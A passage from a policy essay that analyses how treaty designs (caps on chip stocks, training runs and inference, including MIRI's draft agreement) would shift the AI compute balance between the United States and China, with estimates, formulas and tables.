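| Known AI supercomputers (Epoch) | 2025 | 5 | 20 |
| Owned and rented compute (ChinaTalk) | End of 2025 | 5 | 20 |
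| Compute located in each country (Epoch) | 2022 to October 2026 | 7 | 14 |
| Owned compute, without smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | End of 2025 | 10 | 10 |
| Huawei site and Colossus 2 (Epoch) | November 2026 | 14 | 7 |
| New chips from Huawei and Nvidia (Epoch) | 2026 | 26 | 4 |

If allowances were proportional, Chinese negotiators would do best with an early date for the count and the inclusion of smuggled and rented chips. They could also ask for a measure that credited fast memory, which would raise the value of their H20s. American negotiators would prefer a recent date and a count of legal chips only, with a discount for Huawei's weaker software. If the treaty limited yearly additions instead of the total, the Americans would want to base each country's share on this year's production. Under an equal ceiling, China's present stock would not affect its allowance.

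A year's difference in the date could matter a great deal. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is larger than the world's whole stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. If American owners received 70% of it, their stock would grow from 14 million H100-equivalents to about 30 million. Huawei's new output would raise China's stock from 1.8 million, including smuggled chips, to 2.7 million. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from just under eight to about 11, and China's proportional allowance would fall by almost a third. A million imported H200s would have kept the ratio at about eight. The calculation leaves out Google's chips, new smuggling and other Chinese manufacturers, so the actual change could be larger or smaller.

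Each government would also have reasons not to argue its best case. To get credit for smuggled chips, China would have to declare them, which would show Washington how its controls had failed and perhaps who had helped. The United States would have to choose between rewarding the smuggling with a higher allowance and leaving perhaps a third of China's chips out of the count. A baseline that ignored those chips would understate China's compute and let it keep a large hidden stock.

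Estimates can change quickly even when no new chips arrive. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its ownership data by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total. Two weeks later it added smuggled chips, which by its median estimate raised China's total by about half.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed that the law allow chip exports only while American data centres have at least ten times as much compute as China's. Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept a ratio of eight or nine. They point out that American estimates of Huawei's 2025 output were 200,000 chips, while outside estimates were about 800,000. Their own range for the ratio, nine to twelve, includes Moolenaar's threshold, so the same evidence could justify either allowing the sales or stopping them.

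## Who gains under limits on training runs and limits on chip stocks

Even if negotiators agreed that the compute ratio today is ten to one, their treaty could lower it to one to one, hold it at ten to one or let it rise much higher. The outcome depends on what they limit (chip stocks, the growth of those stocks or single training runs), how high they set the limit, and whether the trailing country can get chips.

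### Five caps on the same two countries

Suppose country A has 100 units of compute, country B has 10, and both would grow 2.5-fold a year without a cap. The ratio of A's compute to B's would then stay at ten, and by the lag formula B would always be about 2.5 years behind. The table shows the ratio under five different caps. Its last column instead assumes that B can get few chips and its compute grows only 20% a year.

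| Cap | Ratio at the start | After three years | In the long run | After three years if B is short of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Both stocks frozen | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal per-run limit: largest run | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Equal per-run limit: total compute | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
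| Equal growth limit of 50% a year | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Freezing both stocks gives the same ratio between A and B as having no cap, but it keeps B from ever reaching 100 units, A's present level, which B would reach in 2.5 years without a cap.

Under an equal ceiling of 100, the ratio falls to 4 after one year and 1.6 after two, and the countries are level after 2.5 years. During that time, B grows as fast as it would have without a treaty, while A gives up a tenfold expansion. American critics have this kind of cap in mind, and their objection to it is correct on these assumptions.

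A ceiling of 10 units for each country makes them equal immediately, because A has to retire nine tenths of its stock. B gains a lot relative to A but can't expand its own stock. This cap is also the hardest to police. If A secretly kept 5 of the 90 units it had promised to retire, it would have 15 units against B's 10, an advantage of 50%. Under a ceiling of 100, 5 hidden units would give A an advantage of only 5% once B reached the ceiling. B would have good reason to sign only if inspectors could account for nearly every chip in A.

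A per-run limit restricts the size of the largest training run but lets total chip stocks keep growing. Suppose the limit equals A's largest run today, which uses all 100 of A's units for three months, and B's largest run is a tenth of that. After about 2.5 years B has 100 units and can train a model at the limit. It could finish such a run half a year sooner by starting when it has 50 units and using them for six months. After three years A has about 1,560 units and can do 15 runs at the limit at once, while B has 156 and can do one. A can use the extra runs to test methods, or to train several versions of a model and keep the best. B has caught up in the size of its largest run, but A can still do about ten times as much training and experimenting.

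If both countries may grow by at most 50% a year, A has 338 units after three years and B has 34. The ratio is still ten, but the gap has widened from 90 units to 304. The shared limit has also more than doubled B's lag, from 2.5 years to 5.7.

### If the country behind cannot get chips

An equal ceiling of 100 helps B only if B can reach it. At 20% annual growth, B has 17 units after three years and needs almost 13 years to reach the ceiling. If B can't get any more chips, the ceiling has the same effect as a freeze.

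If B has a shortage and there is no cap, A's advantage would rise from 10 to 90 in three years. A freeze would hold it at 10, so B would now gain from signing. For the same reason, the better American export controls work, the more relative compute the United States gives up under any limit on chip stocks. It would give up much less under a per-run limit. A's largest run could no longer grow, but A's advantage in total compute would still rise to 90, and after three years B's largest run would be only about a sixth of A's.

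Even a freeze keeps the ratio constant only if B can replace its chips, which usually last a few years. If B lost a fifth of its chips each year and couldn't replace any, while A replaced all of its own, the ratio would double to about 20 within three years. Under an equal ceiling of 10, A would have about twice as much compute as B after the same three years.

Few companies could supply those replacements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that American companies design most AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and three Korean and American companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. If a treaty set equal ceilings without terms on chip supply, the US government and its allies would therefore decide much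 of the outcome.

### The MIRI draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full treaty text written by researchers at MIRI. Its fifteen articles would stop work towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections. Other countries could join, and the researchers expect most will.

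The core of the draft is a set of limits on training runs:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run above 10^22 FLOP needs advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

The technical body could grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars or safety tests, subject to either country's veto.

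The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is very low. It is about one three-hundredth of the earlier example, in which 100,000 H100s run for 90 days. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a 10^24 FLOP run would cost about a million dollars, and DeepSeek's R1 model used four times as much compute. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, which might be too late. MIRI limits FLOP instead because developers can estimate it before training. Because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, MIRI set the limit below the size of existing models that it does not consider dangerous in this way. People could keep using those models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

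The limits on runs would not work if developers could train on unmonitored chips. The draft therefore requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half speed with 8-bit numbers reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could do a modest run but would find an illegal one impractical. The draft also defines an H100-equivalent by its speed with 16-bit numbers, which avoids the ambiguity in China's official total.

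Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. It would then update the register every 90 days. Chip transfers would need the technical body's approval, and the body would also supervise the destruction of old chips. Tracking would begin at the factory, and a plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

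Restrictions would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not make AI more capable in general.

The draft leaves most decisions about chip production for later. The Executive Council may limit total annual output, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. But the draft sets no production figure, and it gives neither country a share of the output or a ceiling on its stock. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, kept the training limits and the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

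### Why it limits runs instead of stocks

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher treaty in which countries would destroy their AI chips and stop making new ones. They chose to let countries keep the chips because they believe inspectors can distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones. For example, training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running existing models does. Inspectors could insist on slow connections, so that a data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors couldn't verify what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

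A limit on training runs can also work with less accurate chip counts than a tight stock cap. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. The treaty text allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but their own timetable gives the smallest ones up to two years. A hidden cluster of 50 H100s would need almost eight months to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand such clusters would seriously breach a stock cap, but they would threaten the run limit mainly if their owners could link them for a single run. That is one reason for the restriction on research into training across many sites.

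### Whom the draft would favour

Of the five designs, MIRI's is closest to an equal per-run limit. Both countries have already passed its limit of 10^24 FLOP, so their largest new runs would be equal in size from the first day, just as they would have equal total compute under the ceiling of 10. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in 12 days. A developer with a hundred times as many chips could reach it in under three hours but would have to stop there too.

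The American advantage in chips would also allow less research than A's advantage does in the example. A country with ten times as many chips could still do ten times as many training runs. But the other country's inspectors could refuse any run above 10^22 FLOP, and developers could not legally use smaller runs to find better general-purpose methods. The extra chips would be most useful for running existing models.

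Scher and colleagues write that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American developers could indeed no longer use their compute to build ever better models, but the lead they hold on the day of signing could last. The best American models were trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP and would stay in service, while no Chinese developer could legally train a new model on that scale. Chinese developers could distil American models, but only within the limits on training, which allow a tenth as much compute for improving an existing model as for building a new one. The gap of about seven months between the two countries' best models might therefore shrink only slowly.

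The trade terms would still let Washington restrict China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The technical body would presume that chip sales between members are acceptable, which is the opposite of current American policy, but the article on trade doesn't oblige Washington to permit such sales under its own law. The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, because a country might join the treaty, build up an industry and then withdraw. Transfers of equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China.

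The research restrictions could hurt Chinese chipmakers further. The draft restricts "advancements" in making AI chips but doesn't specify whether a Chinese factory's attempt to match what TSMC already does would count. If it would, the treaty would protect the lead of the American, Taiwanese and Korean suppliers more firmly than export controls do, because China can legally work around the controls.

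The ratio of US to Chinese total compute could rise or fall. Each country can veto a production limit, so the United States could refuse one and keep expanding its data centres for inference. The ratio might then hold steady or fall if China could buy chips freely, or rise, as in the last column of the table, if it could not. If the countries did agree to produce only replacement chips, they would have to decide who received them. Giving each country enough to replace its own chips would freeze the ratio at today's level.

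On paper, the draft makes China an equal in new training and in governing the treaty. The United States would keep its better models, larger stock of chips and much of its control over chip supply. American critics would have little reason to fear that China would overtake the United States while the treaty lasted, but Chinese critics could fairly object that it locked in part of the American lead.

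The United States and China could both lose ground to a third country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused and did nothing about other countries, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft therefore presumes that members may not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that don't join.

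### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

A fixed limit in FLOP allows better models as methods improve. If methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years

worth of a run at the limit = limit × g^t

measured in the FLOP that would have been necessary at the start. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that g has been about 3. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be worth 9 × 10^24 after two years. After a little over five years it would be worth 3 × 10^26, as much as the 90-day run on 100,000 H100s would be worth at the start. A fixed limit would have delayed models of that quality by about five years without preventing them.

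Estimates of g differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of four to eight for Meta's LLaMA models, with margins of error ranging from no gain to a tenfold gain. It assumes that gains are the same for small and large training runs, because the available data are too sparse to test this.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that assumption. Earlier research had found that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of those years. When they combined their results with estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the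 older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

By one estimate, 88% of the explained progress at the scale of 2023, measured logarithmically, came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs, and developers were making their runs about four times as large each year.

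If this is right, a fixed limit on runs would slow progress in algorithms as well as growth in compute. Part of the yearly gain came from using known methods in ever larger runs, and that part would stop. Only new methods would still improve what can be trained within the limit, so g might be well below 3. But the evidence is limited, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of those companies train now, and the results for 2023 are extrapolations. The study also mainly covers the initial training of a model, with little on methods for improving it afterward.

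An equal limit on training runs can also favour the country whose methods improve faster. If countries A and B train at the same per-run limit but A can do more experiments, A's methods might improve threefold a year while B's improve twofold. If neither learns from the other, after three years A would get 27 times as much from each FLOP as at the start and B would get 8 times as much, putting A ahead by a factor of 3.4. If B instead copies each of A's methods a year late, A's lead stays at a factor of 3. An equal limit on runs therefore favours the country with more chips unless methods spread quickly or, as MIRI proposes, the treaty restricts research into new ones.

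### Lowering the limit over time

The obvious answer to better algorithms is to lower the limit at the rate at which methods improve:

limit after t years = starting limit ÷ g^t

If g is 3, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year, about 10^23 after two, and 10^22 after a little over four. Under MIRI's draft, runs below 10^22 FLOP currently need no permission.

To keep the same control over what people can train, inspectors would also have to keep lowering the threshold at which they monitor clusters, and they could not do so for long. The threshold would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one after two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the computing power of most home computers, so the threshold would reach ordinary computers after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor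 home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

This is their main reason for restricting research. If the restrictions held efficiency gains to 30% a year, the line would take more than ten years to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one. But a few researchers with common hardware might make progress unnoticed. Intelligence agencies would be much more likely to detect a large project.

Progress can also come in jumps. The draft includes an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. The head of the technical body could respond to such a discovery by lowering the limit immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the lower limit would stay only if both countries agreed, so a country that had the new method and wanted to use it could bring back the old limit by refusing.

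A falling limit would be hardest on the country with worse methods. Suppose the technical body lowers the limit threefold a year to match A's progress, while B's methods improve only twofold. A's best permitted new model stays about as good as before, but B's largest permitted run loses a third of its effective compute each year, leaving about 30% after three years. B would do better if the limit fell only twofold a year, to match its own progress, but then A's models would keep improving.

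MIRI's list of approved techniques could narrow this difference by making methods less secret. Developers would have to submit their training code to get approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP, and Chinese inspectors would check American companies' code. The inspectors could not take copies away, but they could learn from what they read. An American company with a secret method would have to reveal it to them or leave it out of new runs above that size, and either choice would help Chinese developers catch up.

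## Running AI models outside a training cap

A limit on training runs restricts how good a new model can be, but not how much work a country gets out of it afterward. If American and Chinese developers both trained up to the limit and had equally capable models, the United States could still run more copies at once because it has more chips. It could also let each copy spend longer on a problem, or use AI for jobs that Chinese companies would have to leave to people.

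### How many AI workers each country could field

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. A digital worker gets through as much in a day as a person does in eight hours, counting only tasks that AI can already do. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough to produce some 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, its main model at the time. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

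Epoch then had to decide how many tokens make a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, and by that measure OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used far more tokens than that on a day's worth of programming tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. Using that token count instead, OpenAI had the equivalent of between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch's overall estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

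Seven million workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, and each worker uses roughly 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP a day. The table applies that rate to the estimates of American and Chinese compute at the end of 2025 and assumes each country uses half its chips for inference.

| | United States | China, with smuggled and rented chips | China, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 14 million | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
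| Used for inference | 7 million | 1.4 million | 0.7 million |
| AI workers at 15 per chip | 105 million | 21 million | 10.5 million |
| AI workers if each uses ten times as much compute | 10.5 million | 2.1 million | about 1 million |

The United States could field five to ten times as many AI workers as China, or match China's numbers and give each worker five to ten times as much compute. A limit on training runs would barely restrict the use of these workers. The 105 million American AI workers would use about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP a day, equal to the compute of 150 training runs at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

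The ratio is more reliable than the totals. Epoch's interval runs from 6 million to over 4 billion American workers, and the Chinese number would change in proportion. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* suggests that 105 million is too high. *The finances of AI* estimates that all the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models. The two counts use different units, since an agent that works around the clock may do the work of several people, but the later count covers many more chips.

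The length of the task also matters, because a chip has to read back its stored record of the text so far to write each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that the newest Nvidia chips in the world at the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. Long tasks therefore favour chips with fast memory, such as China's H20s.

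China could also narrow the gap with models that need less compute. According to Chan (2026), Chinese developers rely on models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, and they store numbers less precisely. If a Chinese worker needed a fifth as much compute as an American one, China could run 105 million workers instead of 21 million. Savings that large are plausible, because Epoch AI thinks the chips shipped through 2027 could run billions of agents on efficient open models. But anyone can download those models, including American companies, which have more chips to run them on. Open models also trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

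### How far inference can replace training

A model often does better if it gets more compute while it works. It may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times so that its user can keep the best attempt. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites estimates that ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much training. His rule of thumb amounts to

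equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

By this rule, if an American and a Chinese model were equally good, running the American copy with five times as much compute would have the same effect as training it with three times as much. Running it with ten times as much would match training it with five times as much. So even if both countries obeyed the same training limit, American AI could do better work and more of it, though a chip used to improve one copy's work can't run another copy at the same time.

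A country could use much more inference on a few important tasks. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10^27. By the table's numbers, the United States could run about 10,000 workers at that level and China about 2,000.

That example may be too optimistic. Ord's estimates come from studies published in 2021 and 2023, before today's reasoning models, and the exchange rate may have changed since. Many methods also stop improving with more inference at some point. Developers have raised that limit, and OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where someone can check the answer, and on tasks that take people a long time.

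A strict limit on further training might not prevent any of this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) finds that developers may need very little compute to teach an existing model to benefit from extra inference. But a shift from training to inference has one advantage for people who want a cap for safety reasons. New abilities would be expensive to use at first, and few copies could run at once. Ord thinks this might give researchers time to study the first human-level systems before those systems transform society.

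OpenAI, a leading developer, used about half its compute for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, R&D took the larger share. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives a reported ratio of one to four between training and inference. That ratio can be consistent with an even split between R&D and inference, because R&D includes experiments as well as the training of finished models. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of R&D compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If they took a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute, its ratio of final training to inference would be about one to four.

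### Where training and inference overlap

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, while adjusting the model is training. If the attempts took nine tenths of the compute and a treaty capped only the compute used for adjustments, a developer could use ten times the permitted amount in total without breaking the treaty.

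Ord uses AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, to show how much developers can improve a model with the compute they use to run it. The program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through many possible continuations before each move. DeepMind then trained it to predict the results of that search, so that it played better even without searching, and repeated the process with the stronger version. Ord thinks a similar cycle might cause explosive growth in the abilities of language models.

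Developers can also train the next model on outputs from a model doing ordinary work. They could have it write many proofs or programs and keep the correct ones, or have it revise essays several times and keep the best. An inspector who watched only this work would see permitted inference. A country with more chips could prepare better data this way and get a better model from a training run of the same size.

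This overlap weakens one of the checks that MIRI's researchers propose, which is to limit data centres to connections too slow for training large new models. Reinforcement learning requires fewer exchanges of updates between chips, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out, so developers can more easily spread it over distant sites. Inspectors would need to know where a model's outputs go as well as how the chips connect.

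### What the United States gains from more chips

RAND makes the fullest argument that deployment favours the United States. It compares compute to factory equipment: a company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but a rival with ten can make far more of it, spread its fixed costs and experiment with new products. RAND argues that with roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could deploy ten times as many AI employees in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. Their work would raise productivity and strengthen the economy, which would compound the advantage. However, RAND's own chart shows the United States with 77% of compute and China with 12%, a ratio of a little over six.

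Extra workers are valuable only if they have something useful to do. Demand seems sufficient for now. Epoch AI finds that the world's inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand grow about tenfold. The savings can also be large. Epoch AI estimates that a programming task that takes an engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 could be done by GPT-5 for $1 to $10.

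The compounding is less certain. AI still can't do many parts of most jobs, and a company that automates the rest may gain little until people finish their share. Epoch also points out that the world's workforce is more than a hundred times larger than its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers. Compounding would be most plausible in AI research because the leading laboratories have only about 10,000 employees in total. If the models could do that research, a small fraction of 7 million digital workers would outnumber those employees.

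### What China gains from "AI Plus" and open models

China's strategy depends less on having the most chips than on putting AI to use. Astral Codex Ten divides the contest into compute, models and applications, and expects China to do best in applications. In this view, Chinese leaders can tolerate models that are one or two years behind if Chinese companies and the armed forces put them to work sooner, for example in robots and drones.

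The "AI Plus" programme fits that strategy, and China also has the factories and suppliers to put AI into machines. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies have some of the best robot software, but Chan thinks they may struggle to match Chinese production.

By the end of June 2026, China had more than 700 million users of generative AI, over half its population, and more than 30% of its larger manufacturers were using AI, according to Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). In the United States, one in five workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. These figures don't show which country is ahead, because the Chinese user count includes people who have used a chatbot once, while the US figure measures workers handing over part of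 their job. The factory figure also includes quality inspection by camera, which can need far less compute than an agent that reasons for hours. China can therefore gain a lot from some uses of AI without many advanced chips.

Token counts seem more comparable but have their own problems. A Chinese official put the country's use at over 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, cautioned that no independent data were immediately available to verify this. Google alone recently claimed 1.2 billion tokens a second across its services, or about 104 trillion a day. Epoch cites an estimate for all the world's providers that comes to roughly 440 trillion a day. Yet China alone passed 500 trillion a day in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as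 compute demand grows* (2026). Rapid growth could explain some of the difference, but the sources probably don't count tokens the same way. A token from a large model also takes more compute than one from a small model, and may be worth more.

Chinese models are popular abroad because many are free to download and cheap to run. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for 13 straight weeks up to late July, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). This is good evidence that they appeal to developers who compare prices, but OpenRouter's data leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Google.

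RAND expected China's shortage of compute to limit its ability to offer AI services abroad. Open models partly overcome this, since foreign users can run them on their own chips. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. But an American company then benefits from the work. Open models will also become less attractive if models come to depend more on inference, because each user will have to pay for much more compute. Ord similarly points out that someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. A shift toward inference would therefore reduce what China can gain from copying and make American chips more valuable.

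### Three ways to treat inference in a treaty

Negotiators could count inference under the cap. Limits on training still help identify which models need attention, but *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes from earlier research that governments also need rules for inference. Limiting the compute for each task would prevent the United States from using extra chips to get better answers, but it would still have five to ten times as many AI workers. An equal quota for each country's total inference would remove that advantage once China had enough chips to use its quota. China would benefit most from a quota well above its current use, since a tight quota would hold back its "AI Plus" program. Any equal quota below current American use would idle chips that American companies have already bought.

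Counting inference would also require much more intrusive inspection. Ord explains that training thresholds single out potentially dangerous models, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how each user ran a model. Inspectors might have to examine the daily work of banks, hospitals and armies. He suggests a simpler rule that sets a lower training threshold for models whose developers have prepared them to use large amounts of inference. This would bring more of the capable models under the cap, but the United States could still run more copies of any legal model.

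A cap on total chip stocks would avoid having to separate training from inference, because a chip counts the same whatever it does. A freeze would suit the United States, and an equal ceiling at the American level would suit China if it could get the chips. But neither version would fix the number of AI agents each country could run. In one year, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work. Some of that gain probably came from newer chips with faster memory, which a freeze might block, but better software would continue to help both countries.

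The third remedy is to leave deployment uncapped, which would give both countries a reason to accept the training cap. American companies could keep selling AI services and using their larger stock of chips. China could continue "AI Plus", which its policymakers might value highly if Chan is right about their priorities. Both countries would give up less than under either of the other remedies. The United States would gain more, though, and its lead in workers would widen if export controls kept China short of chips. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for reliable access to chips in return.

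Uncapped deployment would also give developers the strongest incentive to disguise training as inference. A treaty could reduce that risk by leaving services for customers unlimited but counting all compute used to produce training data toward the cap, including failed attempts in reinforcement learning. That would close the tenfold loophole in the earlier example. It would constrain American developers more than Chinese ones, because they have more inference compute for generating data, and China's factories and hospitals could still use the models they already have.

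## What a lead is worth below a ceiling

If the US and China agree on a level of ability that no model may exceed, it is less clear that being ahead in AI will keep mattering, as both camps assume. The leader would stop at the ceiling, and the follower would eventually reach it too. The value of the lead would depend on what the leader does before then, and on how much a country can gain from having more AI of the same quality.

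### Decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme fear about falling behind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". His answer depended mostly on how quickly AI goes from human ability to far beyond it. In past races for important technologies, such as the atomic bomb and satellites, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If the AI transition takes decades, several projects will probably make it together. If it takes hours or days, a project six months ahead will finish before anyone else starts.

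Bostrom expected AI progress to speed up after what he called the crossover, when a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's. A lead of a few months could be decisive if it took one country past that point first. A ceiling below the crossover would keep both countries from gaining a decisive lead this way for as long as they obeyed it, though either could still gain one more slowly.

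Nobody knows how low that ceiling would have to be. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he attributes most of the company's rapid progress in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, but he also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. If he is right, a safe ceiling might have to be close to what models can do today. If the ceiling were a few generations higher, the crossover could fall below it, and the countries would still be racing for the prize that Bostrom described.

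A low ceiling would also suit China's strategy of putting slightly weaker models to work sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, so the strategy has to work until then. It would fail if American models became superintelligent while Chinese ones were still approaching that level, because China's advantage in robots and drones would then matter much less. A ceiling that prevented superintelligence would remove this danger.

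### How a lead could last

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei compared very powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all as good as Nobel Prize winners in any field. He expected it to speed up science and the economy, and probably to help analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. But Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that today's models could transform science, medicine and the economy even if nobody built anything more powerful. A ceiling at the present level would therefore leave the US and China plenty to compete for.

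A country that reaches the ceiling first can turn a temporary advantage into factories, patents and weapons that it keeps. For the economy as a whole, a rough formula is

advantage = ((1 + growth with AI) / (1 + growth without it))^(years ahead)

Suppose AI at the ceiling raises economic growth from 2% a year to 5%, and the United States gets there two years before China. The American economy gains about 6% on China's during those two years. After that both grow at 5%, so the United States keeps its 6% gain but doesn't add to it. If the head start lasted ten years, the gain would be 34%. If AI raised growth to 20%, a two-year head start would yield a 38% gain. A short lead below a ceiling is therefore worth a lot only if AI changes growth drastically.

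In this example, the leader's lasting advantage comes from the length of its head start. That advantage would compound after the follower reaches the ceiling only if the leader kept growing faster, for example because it could run five to ten times as many AI workers and had useful work for them all.

A country can use a lead more quickly in computer security. Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, proved that AI models "are now tools of global and national strategic consequence". The first country with such a model can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software, or to find flaws in its rival's software and break in. Intruders can leave hidden ways to return, so their access may outlast the lead. But once the rival has an equally good model, its defenders can use it to find the intruders and fix the same flaws. A lead in hacking would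 probably fade below a ceiling unless the attacker used it to damage something slow to replace, such as chip factories, or to sabotage the rival's AI research.

Bauschard thinks Amodei hasn't shown how a lead in models becomes military domination. He thinks an advantage matters if one country can do something to the other that the other can't detect, counter or recover from. A better benchmark score doesn't show that it can. Besides models, drones need minerals, factories, energy, engineers and military units trained to use them. These take years to build up, so an advantage in them could last much longer than one in models. But the country with the best model may not have the best factories.

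### How the follower catches up

Under a ceiling on ability, the follower can catch up without any new chips, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level. If the leader can already train a model at the ceiling, and the follower can use only a fraction of the leader's compute for its largest run, then

years to reach the ceiling = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

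The table gives the result for three ratios. It assumes that both countries use equally good methods and that the follower's compute stays constant.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 years | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |
| Threefold | 1.0 year | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Fourfold | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |

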